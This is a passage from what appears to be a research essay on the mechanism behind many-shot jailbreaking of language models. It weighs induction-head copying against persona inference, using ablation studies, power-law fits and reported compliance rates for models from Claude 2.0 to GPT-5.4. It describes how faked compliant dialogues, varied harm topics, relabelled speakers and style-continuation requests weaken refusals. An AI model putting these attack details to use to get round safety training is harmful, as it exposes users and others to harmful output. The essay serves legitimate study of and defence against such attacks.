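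These results show that induction circuits can smooth, and that small transformers learn to use them this way. They don't show that transformers smooth better than the best classical methods, because the comparison was with raw counts and additive smoothing, not Kneser-Ney. They also don't yet extend to deep models or natural text. The symbols in these tasks are interchangeable, and D'Angelo and colleagues show that this limits matching to checking whether two tokens are identical. Words aren't interchangeable, so a language model can also match and copy by meaning, and this difference is likely to matter a lot.

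### Copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words. Models often split a word into several tokens, such as "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word reappears, a head that copies one token at a time would raise the probability of only "w", so they searched for heads that already raise the probability of the second token, "ax", at that point. They found such heads, which they call concept induction heads, in four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token-copying heads attend to the token that comes next, whereas concept heads tend to attend to the end of the coming word, where earlier research found that information about a word's meaning accumulates.

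They then removed each group of heads and gave the models a list of ten words to copy or transform. Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Removing token heads ruined its copying of nonsense but left the tasks about meaning intact. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

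Removing 32 token heads produced the paraphrasing mentioned earlier, in which the models kept the content but lost the exact wording. Llama-2-7B, which normally repeated a long literary sentence perfectly, dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and moved the "opalescent light" to the end. Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a short Python loop, wrote a more compact expression that did the same thing.

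The information that concept heads carry doesn't seem to be specific to any one language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads as Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to write the Chinese word for "child".

This is still copying in our sense, because the content comes from the context and whether two words mean the same thing doesn't depend on who is speaking. But it can do more than copying in the previous section's counting model. If the user switched to Portuguese, a model with concept heads could repeat "genius" in Portuguese without inferring anything about the speaker's character. The evidence covers only words and names, however, and copying a word's meaning isn't enough to produce a new sneer about a lost job.

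### Heads that carry the task

Feucht and colleagues also transferred the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-English prompt to a German-Russian one. The model still translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian. Transferring the outputs of concept heads had changed which word it translated.

Yin and Steinhardt find function-vector heads by first shuffling the answers in a set of examples, so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact examples. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. The head's role is closer to inferring a hidden cause than to copying, since the transferred output can make a model produce antonyms even when the context contains no correct antonym pair.

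Their ablations, introduced in the first section, covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. Yet function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90 to 95% of all heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as removing function-vector heads. In larger models, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size.

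Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads help models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores and lost them later in training, and they saw no heads change in the opposite direction. However, some function-vector heads never went through an induction phase.

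The ablation doesn't quite show that copying hardly matters in larger models, even though removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads had little effect in models above a billion parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt identify induction heads using repeated random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so this test is likely to miss concept heads. Feucht and colleagues found that in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head. Some of the damage from removing function-vector heads may therefore come from losing the ability to copy meanings. The ablation does show that larger models can do without heads that only copy tokens.

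### Strong induction scores, weak dependence

A high induction score doesn't guarantee that a model depends on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of three sizes on ordinary text and compared them with models that also received copying drills, in which a run of 20 random tokens appeared twice. The drills were frequent at the start of training and faded to nothing by the end, and both groups used the same amount of computation. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in the average score on 19 simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list:

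| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | With drills, induction heads removed | With drills, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the models trained with drills lost less performance when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz suggest that the drills had created several redundant copying heads, none of them essential. The drills didn't consistently improve few-shot performance, and at a billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text did best on few-shot tasks. The smallest model improved by 17% when random heads were removed, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. The evidence that drills strengthen induction is also weaker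 at a billion parameters than at the two smaller sizes. Among the heads selected at that size, 12 had positive copying scores in the ordinary model, compared with 6 in the model with drills.

The ordinary billion-parameter model lost 19.5% without its induction heads and only 4% without random ones. The apparent conflict with Yin and Steinhardt may come partly from which heads were removed. Sabry and Belz included induction heads that were also function-vector heads, and when Yin and Steinhardt included them, they too found a larger effect than from removing random heads. Training length may also matter, because Sabry and Belz trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, and function-vector heads, which emerge late, may have had little time to develop.

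The 2022 hypothesis therefore looks too strong, at least if induction means matching tokens. Copying circuits in small transformers smooth their counts nearly as well as possible, and copying circuits also contribute to few-shot learning in language models. But as models grow, few-shot tasks depend increasingly on heads that represent what the examples have in common. None of the models in these ablations has more than about 8 billion parameters, so applying this result to the frontier models of 2026 extrapolates the trend.

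### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Models have many opportunities to copy, since about 60% of the tokens in a popular pretraining collection appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context, as Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. That figure overstates how much copying helps, because it presumably includes many words like "the" that a model could predict without copying.

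Godey and Artzi added a separate copying component to transformers. It assigns a probability to each earlier position and gives that probability to the token there. The model then mixes these probabilities with its ordinary prediction, as Kuhn's cache model did. Unlike Kuhn's model, it sets the mixing weight separately for each token and learns which earlier positions to favour.

Models with the new component, at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, predicted text better than ordinary ones, including tokens they didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to a better training signal, because the gain largely disappeared when they stopped the new component from influencing how the rest of the network learned. The result is therefore not evidence that predicting language is mostly copying. Adding a cache to a trained model brought no gain, perhaps because an ordinary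 transformer already gets most of the benefit a cache could provide.

On the test with repeated random tokens, with sequences 128 tokens long in total, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying component had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models with the copying component still copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how much a model copies, since another part of the network may be doing the copying.

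The ordinary models were also bad at literal copying over long distances. On a sequence of 2,048 tokens, well within the length used in training, an ordinary model with full attention had an NLL of 13.8 per token on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would have scored by guessing evenly among all tokens. A simple program that finds the earlier match would make almost no mistakes. Real models can therefore do worse than the copying baseline as well as better, so a model that picks up a persona more slowly than the baseline predicts may still be copying, but doing it badly.

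### Removing heads and measuring refusal

These experiments used tasks with short correct answers, such as a translated word, and none involved a persona or a refusal. The same heads may not matter when a model adopts someone's manner or starts to comply with harmful requests.

Several papers from 2026 remove heads and measure refusal, but they seem to have chosen the heads by methods other than the induction test. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes two opposed groups of heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, one that promotes continuing the text and one that promotes refusing. Removing three continuation heads lowered an attack's success rate from 16% to about 11% on one set of harmful requests, while removing random heads barely changed it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) likewise found that removing carefully selected heads reduces harmful compliance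 and mostly preserves normal behaviour. Heads that promote continuation might work by copying, but they might equally carry a representation of the task, and these ablations don't distinguish between these explanations.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing any single head from a model with 1.5 billion parameters left its refusal rate at 100%. This is only weak evidence against the copying account, because the NLL of a compliant reply could have changed without affecting the refusal rate. An experimenter could test the account by tracking that NLL as examples accumulate, first with the token-copying heads removed, then with only the concept heads removed, and then with both groups removed. If the examples still had nearly their full effect without either group, copying by these heads could hardly be the main cause.

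## Is many-shot jailbreaking copying?

Nobody seems to have published an ablation of this kind for many-shot jailbreaking. The evidence consists of curves that plot the effect against the number of examples, and experiments that change what the examples contain. The curves are very regular, but several mechanisms could produce them, so the experiments are stronger evidence of the mechanism.

### The original measurements

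Anil and colleagues tested the 2023 models Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt ended with a request that violated usage policies (for instance on deception or discrimination), a yes-or-no question about malevolent traits such as psychopathy, or a harmless question. The examples before the harmless questions had insulting answers.

For the policy violations, a classifier built from Claude 2.0 classified each sampled reply as refusing or complying. It was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled replies. The researchers also recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a fixed harmful answer.

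"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports that the attack on Claude 2.0 fails with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, but the results vary a lot by task. The rate of insults passed 50% at around 8 examples, when compliance with deception requests was still 1.2%. Deception needed 128 examples to reach 51%. With 205 examples, compliance was 73% for deception but only 39% for violent or hateful content. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the malevolent answer nearly every time after more than 128 examples.

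The average NLL followed the same kind of law on every task:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, and K is a floor that no number of examples can lower. If K is zero, α is the slope on a log-log plot. The researchers also found power laws on six harmless datasets, covering things like trivia and logical reasoning, when they tested the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0. This suggests that jailbreaking uses the ordinary machinery of in-context learning, so the question becomes whether that machinery is copying.

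### A toy model with a slope of one

To explain why power laws are so common, Anil and colleagues propose a toy model. Early layers gather the information from each example onto its last token. A single attention head then weights all the examples equally, so it adds the average of their signals,

h_n = (v_1 + … + v_n)/n,

to a token in the final question. The remaining layers turn the question x and this average into a probability of compliance, f(x + h_n).

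As examples accumulate, h_n settles towards the mean signal v, with a typical error that shrinks as 1/√n. These errors average to zero over random choices of examples, so the first-order term of a Taylor expansion disappears. The second-order term remains:

average f(x + h_n) ≈ f(x + v) + Tr(H · S)/(2n).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describe its curvature, and S is the covariance matrix of the signals. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product. The gap between the average compliance rate and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the NLL converges at the same rate if the compliance rate's limit isn't zero. The sign of the last term depends on the curvature, so the derivation explains how fast the compliance rate converges but not why more examples should increase it.

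A variant of the toy model comes closer to the copying baseline. Attention heads usually spend some of their attention on the start token. If that token weighs as much as A examples, the head's average output is

(A · v_start + n · v)/(A + n).

This is the baseline's formula with internal signals in place of probabilities.

However, the toy model doesn't support copying over other explanations. Anil and colleagues note that literal induction copying is a special case of the model, but they built the model by simplifying research on function vectors, in which the averaged signal represents a task.

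Most of the measured slopes are far below 1. For the policy violations, the plotted NLLs stay between about 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 examples, so the slope can't be much more than 0.1 (own calculation). The plots for insults imply a similar limit. For the yes-or-no questions, the plots span several orders of magnitude, so slopes of 1 or more are possible. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, again with shallow slopes, such as 0.013 for insults.

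Answer length probably explains much of the difference. The NLL of a long answer is summed over all its tokens, and most of it comes from the exact choice of words. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the wording contributes 400 however many examples there are, and the rest of the NLL falls as 150/n. Between 1 and 64 examples, the total falls from 550 to 402. Its average slope on a log-log plot is only 0.075, although the part that depends on the number of examples has a slope of 1. But this curve would be almost flat after 8 examples, and the published curves keep falling, so a large constant term can't be the whole explanation.

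For long answers, the NLL mostly measures how predictable the wording is. If a model complied with a request once in a million times, making it always comply would lower the NLL by only 13.8, a small change if the total is 500. A steady fall in the NLL could mean that the model is getting better at predicting the style of the answers while remaining almost as likely to refuse.

### Counting and inference can produce the same curve

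Even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't show that a model copies. The copying baseline's rule comes from Bayesian inference, so a model that used that rule to infer how willing the assistant is to comply would match the baseline at every point on the curve.

Inference about a choice between two characters can also produce a power law if later examples count for less. Without that discount, each example multiplies the odds and the remaining NLL falls exponentially. Bigelow and colleagues include the discount because earlier work had reported power laws.

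We can still run a rough version of the copying baseline on the published response rates, with each compliant example as one observation. For deception requests to Claude 2.0, we can set p0 to 0.004, the rate with one example, and choose A to match the last measurement, which gives A = 78 (own calculation):

| Shots | Measured compliance | Copying baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 17% |
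| 32 | 18% | 29% |
| 64 | 37% | 45% |
| 128 | 51% | 62% |
| 205 | 73% | 73% |

The real model started much more slowly than the counter. We would expect this if the examples first had to overcome a strong presumption that the speaker is the usual Assistant. A low sampling temperature could also explain it, since a temperature of 0.5 would turn the baseline's 9.7% into 1.1%. The simplest kind of inference, where every example carries equal weight, doesn't fit the results either, because each example raised the log-odds of compliance by about 0.21 between 8 and 16 shots but by only 0.012 between 128 and 205 shots.

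The difference between tasks is harder to explain with the counter, because a single fixed A can't fit both. Insults reached 50% after around 8 examples, which implies an A of about 8, a tenth of the value for deception. Inference can explain the difference if deception was less likely to begin with. But insults may also be easier to copy, because the printed examples reuse the same few swear words, while two deceptive plans don't have to share any distinctive wording.

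The copying baseline fits newer models surprisingly well. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images. In the image-based tests, GPT-5.4 complied 16% of the time with no examples, and 34%, 44% and 52% of the time with 4, 8 and 12 examples. With A = 15.7, the baseline predicts 33%, 44% and 52%. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash across image, text and mixed tests, the best-fitting values of A all lie between about 15 and 19, and every prediction is within about 4 percentage points of the measured rate (own calculation).

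The same A also gives reasonable predictions for an experiment not used in the fit. When two, four or six of eight examples were harmful, GPT-5.4 complied with 17%, 31% and 36% of image-based requests, and the baseline predicts 19%, 27% and 36%. Zhang and colleagues explain the same data as inference about whether the model is in a safe or a harmful mode, and their fitted curve has a typical error of 3.5 points on held-out settings.

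But one of their results contradicts plain counting, which treats all compliant answers alike and so predicts that only their number matters. With the number of harmful examples fixed at eight, GPT-5.4's compliance in the image-based tests rose from 31% when the examples covered one category of harm to 46% when they covered eight.

### Examples from other topics

Anil and colleagues had found something similar on Claude 2.0. When every example came from the discrimination category, the attack failed on deception requests. When the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as it did with deception examples. In most other categories, examples from other topics were less effective than matching ones, though compliance still rose steadily as their number grew.

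A literal copier would respond differently to the two sets only if their answers began differently. Soft copying explains the difference better, because a varied set is more likely to include examples close to deception, such as fraud. It also predicts that the attack weakens in most categories, since the closest examples are missing.

If a model infers a persona from the examples, a hundred discriminatory answers suggest a bigoted persona, which won't necessarily help with a scam. Harmful answers on many subjects are better evidence of an assistant that will answer anything. Inference therefore predicts the same broad pattern as soft copying. An experimenter could distinguish the two by varying only the range of topics, while keeping the closest examples equally similar to the final question. Soft copying would then predict no benefit from a wider range.

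Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' finding could reflect either more independent evidence or a better chance of a close match. When part of Anil's team repeated the experiment on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, examples from the request's own category helped most when there were few of them. We would expect this if similarity matters and a large, varied set eventually contains enough close matches. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent benefit from mixed topics in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that unfamiliar content may explain the difference, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues generated new examples.

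Another, simpler argument for the copying explanation is that compliant answers to very different requests often look alike, because many of them skip any objection and go straight to a numbered list. A model could copy the "1." from the start of an answer on one topic to begin an answer on another, and a refusal is unlikely after that opening.

The sample answers that Anil and colleagues print give this worry some support. Of the four, one from each category, three are numbered lists and the discrimination answer is continuous prose. If these samples are typical, layout may explain why the discrimination-only examples failed on deception while the varied examples succeeded. Four answers are very little evidence, but the description of the experiment mentions no control for layout.

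Two checks would help. One is to rewrite all the answers as prose with different openings and repeat the experiment. If the varied set still works much better than the narrow one, shared layout can't be the reason. The other is to see which tokens become more likely. Anil and colleagues' procedure computes each token's NLL before summing them, so it should be easy to see whether the gain is concentrated in the first few tokens or spread through the whole answer.

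The effect of written warnings is some evidence against the kind of copying that doesn't depend on layout. In another of their tests, with 205 examples in the context, adding warnings before and after the dialogue cut compliance from 61% to 2%. The copying baseline can't reproduce a drop of that size. A copier that relied on long exact matches might, because the final warning separated the last question from its answer, while the examples had nothing between question and answer.

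### Changed speaker labels

In the insults task, Anil and colleagues also swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the starting level of the NLL curve but hardly affected its slope.

All three explanations predict a similar slope. The new labels were used throughout the dialogue, so both literal and soft copying could still rely on the same cue before every answer. The examples also gave just as much information about the character behind the label.

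The shift in the starting level is harder to explain with a counter. A counter's zero-shot probability soon stops mattering, so a lasting shift in compliance would require a different A. The new labels seem to have made the attack more effective, and Anil and colleagues suggest this is because post-training had used only the usual labels. If so, an unfamiliar label may weaken the presumption that the speaker is the Assistant. But the NLL of an insulting answer depends mostly on its wording, so the shift may have little to do with how likely the model is to insult.

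The constant slope may be specific to insults. Ackerman and Panickssery used made-up labels with Llama-3.1-8B and found the same slope as before on the insults from Anil and colleagues' data. On three other datasets, all of harmful requests, the slope became significantly flatter. They put the made-up dialogue inside the user's message, so the model may have treated it as a quotation rather than a record of its own replies.

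This distinction should affect a model that infers, because what a quoted assistant did is weaker evidence about the present speaker, but not a model that copies, whether literally or softly. The flatter slopes therefore favour inference, though the new labels were also random strings, which may have been harder to match. The slope for insults may have stayed the same because that task depends more on copied words.

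Anil and colleagues also examined how the model represented the new labels. They computed the average difference between its activations at the user and assistant labels in 1,000 ordinary conversations. They then relabelled the speakers in other conversations, for example as "banana" and "orange", and measured how closely the activations at these words aligned with that difference. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each word came to resemble those at the label it had replaced. This happened even when the assistant spoke first and the two representations started out reversed.

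So the model represents who is playing which role, which literal copying doesn't require. But this evidence is only correlational and comes from ordinary conversations. To test whether the role information matters for jailbreaking, researchers would have to erase it and see whether the examples lose their effect.

### Larger models

Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones tended to learn faster from the examples. Their learning curves were steeper, and they needed fewer examples to reach a given success rate. Simple counting predicts no difference, because every model gets the same examples. Soft copying can explain the difference if larger models detect similarity between requests more accurately, and inference can explain it if larger models can represent more characters and tasks.

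The pattern isn't universal. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues could fit results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a formula in which model size affected the starting level but not the slope. The same formula didn't fit the psychopathy questions.

Whether a larger model learns faster can also depend on the scale used. In Zhang and colleagues' text-based tests, 12 examples raised compliance from 37% to 72% in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and from 21% to 60% in the 30-billion-parameter version. The larger model moved further in log-odds, by 1.75 against 1.46, but it was slightly harder to move under the copying baseline, with an A of about 12 against 10 (own calculation). A claim about the speed of learning therefore already assumes something about the mechanism.

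The ablations in the previous section suggested that larger models depend less on token-copying heads in few-shot tasks. This may not hold with hundreds of examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance the most, but the damage to text prediction from removing induction heads grew with position in a 4,096-token context.

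### Long contexts without harmful examples

Kim and colleagues found that long stretches of harmless, repetitive or even meaningless text can also weaken refusals in some models, sometimes as much as harmful examples do.

Copying can explain part of this. The assistant in a harmless dialogue answers every question, so if the copied behaviour is answering, harmless examples support it as well as harmful ones. Kim and colleagues similarly interpret their results as a general tendency to respond regardless of content. But meaningless prose contains no answers to copy and reveals little about any speaker. The more natural explanation for its effect is that the effects of safety training fade in long contexts, perhaps because that training included few long conversations.

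Other details of their study point to degradation. Context length predicted success better than the number of examples did, and in several models success rose, fell and then rose again as the context grew. If the models were counting examples or steadily accumulating evidence, we would not expect the fall. However, these patterns were clearest when the prompt included an instruction that encouraged compliance. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length, so a long context may weaken safety training chiefly when something else is already undermining it.

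Post-training also seems to change which examples work best. In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as both copying and inference predict. In the post-trained version, harmless examples were more effective. Perhaps training against harmful dialogues made the model more likely to refuse when its context contains them, but not when it contains harmless ones.

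Degradation can't be the main cause of the original result on Claude 2.0, though. The discrimination-only examples filled the context with many harmful exchanges and still failed to make the model comply with deception requests, so they served as a control for length. Studies of newer models need a similar control to separate learning from the effect of a longer context. A researcher could fill the same number of tokens with harmless dialogue and count only the extra compliance from harmful examples as learning.

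### Current models

The commercial models of 2024 and 2025 resisted many-shot jailbreaking much better than Claude 2.0 did. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Rates for small open models were much higher and reached as high as 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, although the paper's table and text give different numbers of examples for these results.

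These rates come from different requests and a different judge, so we can't compare them exactly with the older ones, but they suggest that the effect hasn't simply grown with model capability. Context could still change GPT-4o's behaviour, even though a long run of examples mostly could not. When conversations escalated gradually, it complied with between 46% and 100% of requests, depending on the benchmark.

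Chen and colleagues also tracked the internal representation of a single harmful request as they added examples. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it moved step by step from the region where harmful requests usually lie towards the region of harmless ones, and had crossed into it with 16 examples. They interpret this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. But they measured activations at the last token before the reply, where a model about to answer might well look different from one about to refuse, whatever the cause. The same movement could occur whether the model was copying the opening of the example replies or had inferred a new character.

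Most recently, Zhang and colleagues found that 12 examples raised compliance in text-based tests from 11% to 47% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers had altered both the examples and the final requests to make them more effective, so we shouldn't take these figures as a sign that ordinary many-shot jailbreaking has become easier again. The alterations probably explain why the models complied so often with no examples.

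So context examples can still weaken refusals in models from 2026, but nobody seems to have published an NLL curve for such a model. Measuring one requires token probabilities, which companies often don't release. The evidence on slopes therefore comes mainly from 2023 models and small open models. A newer model could have a low response rate even while its NLL curve is still falling.

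## Do models infer a character from its answers?

The inference account of in-context learning starts from the observation that documents usually keep to one subject and one kind of writing. A short biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that can recognise a biography will predict its words better than one that can't. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that pretraining therefore teaches models to infer a hidden concept behind each document, and that examples in a prompt trigger the same inference. In their example, the prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although the word isn't in the prompt.

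The probability formula from the first section applies here, with concepts as the hidden causes. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is e^(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, wrong concepts lose weight exponentially. Prompts complicate this inference because they contain jumps, such as from "German" to "Gandhi", that real biographies don't. Xie and colleagues prove that inference still finds the right concept if each example carries more information about it than these jumps obscure. Longer examples carry more information, and they raised accuracy in the experiments.

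Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents, each generated from one of five concepts. In-context learning failed when every training document came from the same concept, and when the training text was random, even though random text contains every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. It also failed when the prompt came from a concept outside the five. A circuit that counts which tokens followed which in the prompt should have made at least some progress in that last case, as the transformers of Edelman and colleagues did with new Markov chains. The models of Xie and colleagues seem instead to have chosen from a list of known concepts.

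Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that one small transformer can both recognise familiar causes and count. They trained transformers on simple random processes, such as rolls of a biased die. For dice from the training set, the model's internal state was close to a weighted average of one vector per die, and the weights approximated the exact posterior probability of each die given the rolls so far. For unfamiliar dice, the model relied on statistics of the context, such as how often each face had come up, and represented them in directions nearly perpendicular to the die vectors. This ability emerged only when training had covered enough different dice. Large language models train on far more varied material, so they can probably do both.

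### Counting is inference too

The copying baseline's rule, as mentioned earlier, comes from Bayesian inference, and the derivation shows which hypotheses a counter considers. Suppose a behaviour follows a cue with some fixed but unknown probability θ. We can describe our initial uncertainty about θ by a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(A·p0 − 1) · (1 − θ)^(A·(1 − p0) − 1)

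and whose mean is p0. If the behaviour then occurs c times in n trials, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by θ^c · (1 − θ)^(n − c). The result is another beta distribution, with mean

(c + A·p0) / (n + A).

This is the baseline's formula. With A = 2 and p0 = ½, it becomes add-one smoothing for two outcomes. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses add-one smoothing as its standard for how a Bayesian learner should treat coin flips.

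Whether language models are Bayesian is a different question from whether they copy. The dispute about copying is over which hypotheses the examples support. In the copying baseline, every hypothesis is a frequency, such as "'Yes' follows this kind of question 70% of the time". A character is a richer hypothesis because it predicts different answers to different questions. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs questions whose answers can't be predicted from the frequencies.

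### A questionnaire that defeats counting

The questionnaires of Bigelow and colleagues meet this requirement. They are balanced, so the persona answers "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the rest. The main experiments cover five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism), with 1,000 statements each. The context contains up to 128 of these statements with the persona's answers, and the experiments measure the probability that the model gives the persona's answer to a new statement.

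Take any predictor that ignores the new statement and gives "Yes" a probability q, which may depend on the earlier answers in any way at all. It matches the persona with probability q on half of the statements and 1 − q on the other half, so its average is

½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½.

q cancels out, so this holds whatever the counts are. The average NLL of the persona's answer is also at least ln 2, or about 0.69, and it rises if the predictor gives the two answers unequal probabilities.

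The copying baseline depends slightly on the statement, because it includes the model's zero-shot probabilities. But this doesn't help, since without examples the model mostly gives the persona's answers low probability. If that probability is 0.02 on average and A = 16, the baseline reaches only 0.45 after 128 examples (own illustration). With more examples it would approach 0.5 but never exceed it.

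Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving the persona's answer rises from low to nearly 1 within 128 examples, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B begins to match the persona after only a few. Counting "Yes" and "No" answers can't explain this. Anil and colleagues used questionnaires from the same collection, so counting probably can't explain their finding that models gave the malevolent answer nearly every time, either.

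A counter would do well if it tallied answers already labelled as fitting the persona. But as with the labelled insults, the labels would supply the ability we are trying to explain.

### Could soft copying pass?

The best argument for the copying explanation is that the new statement resembles some of those already in the context. If the context contains a "Yes" to a statement about using people and a "No" to one about caring for them, a soft copier can answer a new statement about manipulating a colleague by reusing the answer to the most similar earlier statement. With 128 statements about a single trait, it should often find a close match.

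A simple baseline could show how far soft copying explains the model's answers. It would represent each statement by a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its meaning) and answer each new statement like its nearest neighbours in the context. Its curve could then be compared with the model's. If the baseline also gave nearly perfect answers after 128 examples, the model's high plateau would be weak evidence for inference. The start of the curve would be more informative, because a soft copier has very few statements to match after only a handful of examples. Even then, one cruel example and one kind one might be enough if its measure of similarity happened to sort statements by how cruel they are.

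A sharper test would use nearly identical statements with opposite answers. Suppose the context answers "Yes" to "I would lie to a colleague to get promoted", and the new statement is "I would never lie to a colleague to get promoted". Nine of the new statement's ten words occur in the earlier one, so a model that copies answers by matching wording should lean towards "Yes", but a ruthless character would say "No". To test for copying by meaning, the statements could describe the same act with different motives, such as lying to a friend to take her money and lying to a friend to spare her feelings.

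Post-training makes most models reject statements like these, so a model could also match a psychopath's answers by inferring that its task is to reverse its usual answers, without inferring a character. A few factual questions would distinguish the two, because a model that reverses everything should deny that Paris is in France, and a psychopath has no particular reason to.

### From questionnaires to free text

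If a model infers a character from examples, the examples should also affect its answers to questions where it has nothing to copy. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice, on either risky investments or extreme sports. The advice appeared either as earlier replies in a question-and-answer pattern or as documents to consult. Gemini then answered questions about other subjects, and another model judged whether its replies were misaligned.

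Some of the 64 test questions touched on money or danger, so a separate analysis covered 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in crisis. These included questions about wishes and philosophy. Replies to them were misaligned 28.6% of the time after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% when the same advice appeared as documents.

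A soft copier has little to copy here, because none of the examples answers a question like the new one. A reckless character, however, would have views on many subjects. The evidence would be stronger if we knew what the bad replies contained. A model could answer a question about its wishes with more investment tips, and the judge's score alone wouldn't distinguish this from a new kind of bad answer.

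The documents are a weaker control than they seem because they lack the question-and-answer pattern. A model that copies by relying on the cue before each reply would also show almost no effect. Liu and colleagues therefore restored the pattern but labelled the exchanges as negative examples or as involving third parties, and the effect was still absent. This result fits inference better than copying, because what someone else said, or what one should avoid saying, is poor evidence about the present speaker.

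But one of their results is hard to explain by character inference alone. When the financial advice appeared as a log of an assistant's responses inside the user's message, only 3.9% of replies were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%, and the same request raised the rate for documents from zero to 68.0%. A model can follow this instruction without inferring anything about who is speaking. Instructions can't fully explain the results either, because the ordinary question-and-answer format had a large effect without one.

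The spread to other subjects doesn't occur in every model either. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between the two formats (10.9 points for financial advice), and several other frontier and open models showed none. The models without a gap may not infer characters from examples, or their prior for the Assistant may be too strong for eight examples to overcome. Repeating the experiment with many more examples would help distinguish these explanations.

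*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a related effect within a single passage written in the voice of a role. With an ordinary prompt, the model assigned very low probability to the opening tokens. Over the next several dozen tokens, the probabilities rose towards the level seen when the prompt named the role. One speculative explanation in the paper is that the model moves from the Assistant to the role as evidence accumulates. Giving higher probability to recently used words would also produce a rise, so a test of this explanation would need a control passage that reuses the role's vocabulary in somebody else's voice.

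### Odds that grow with each answer

Bigelow and colleagues fit their questionnaire results with a short equation for the log odds of the persona:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1 − α).

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they carry. A positive α makes later examples add less than earlier ones, whereas they would all add the same amount if α were zero. The logistic function turns log odds into a probability, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1 − α).

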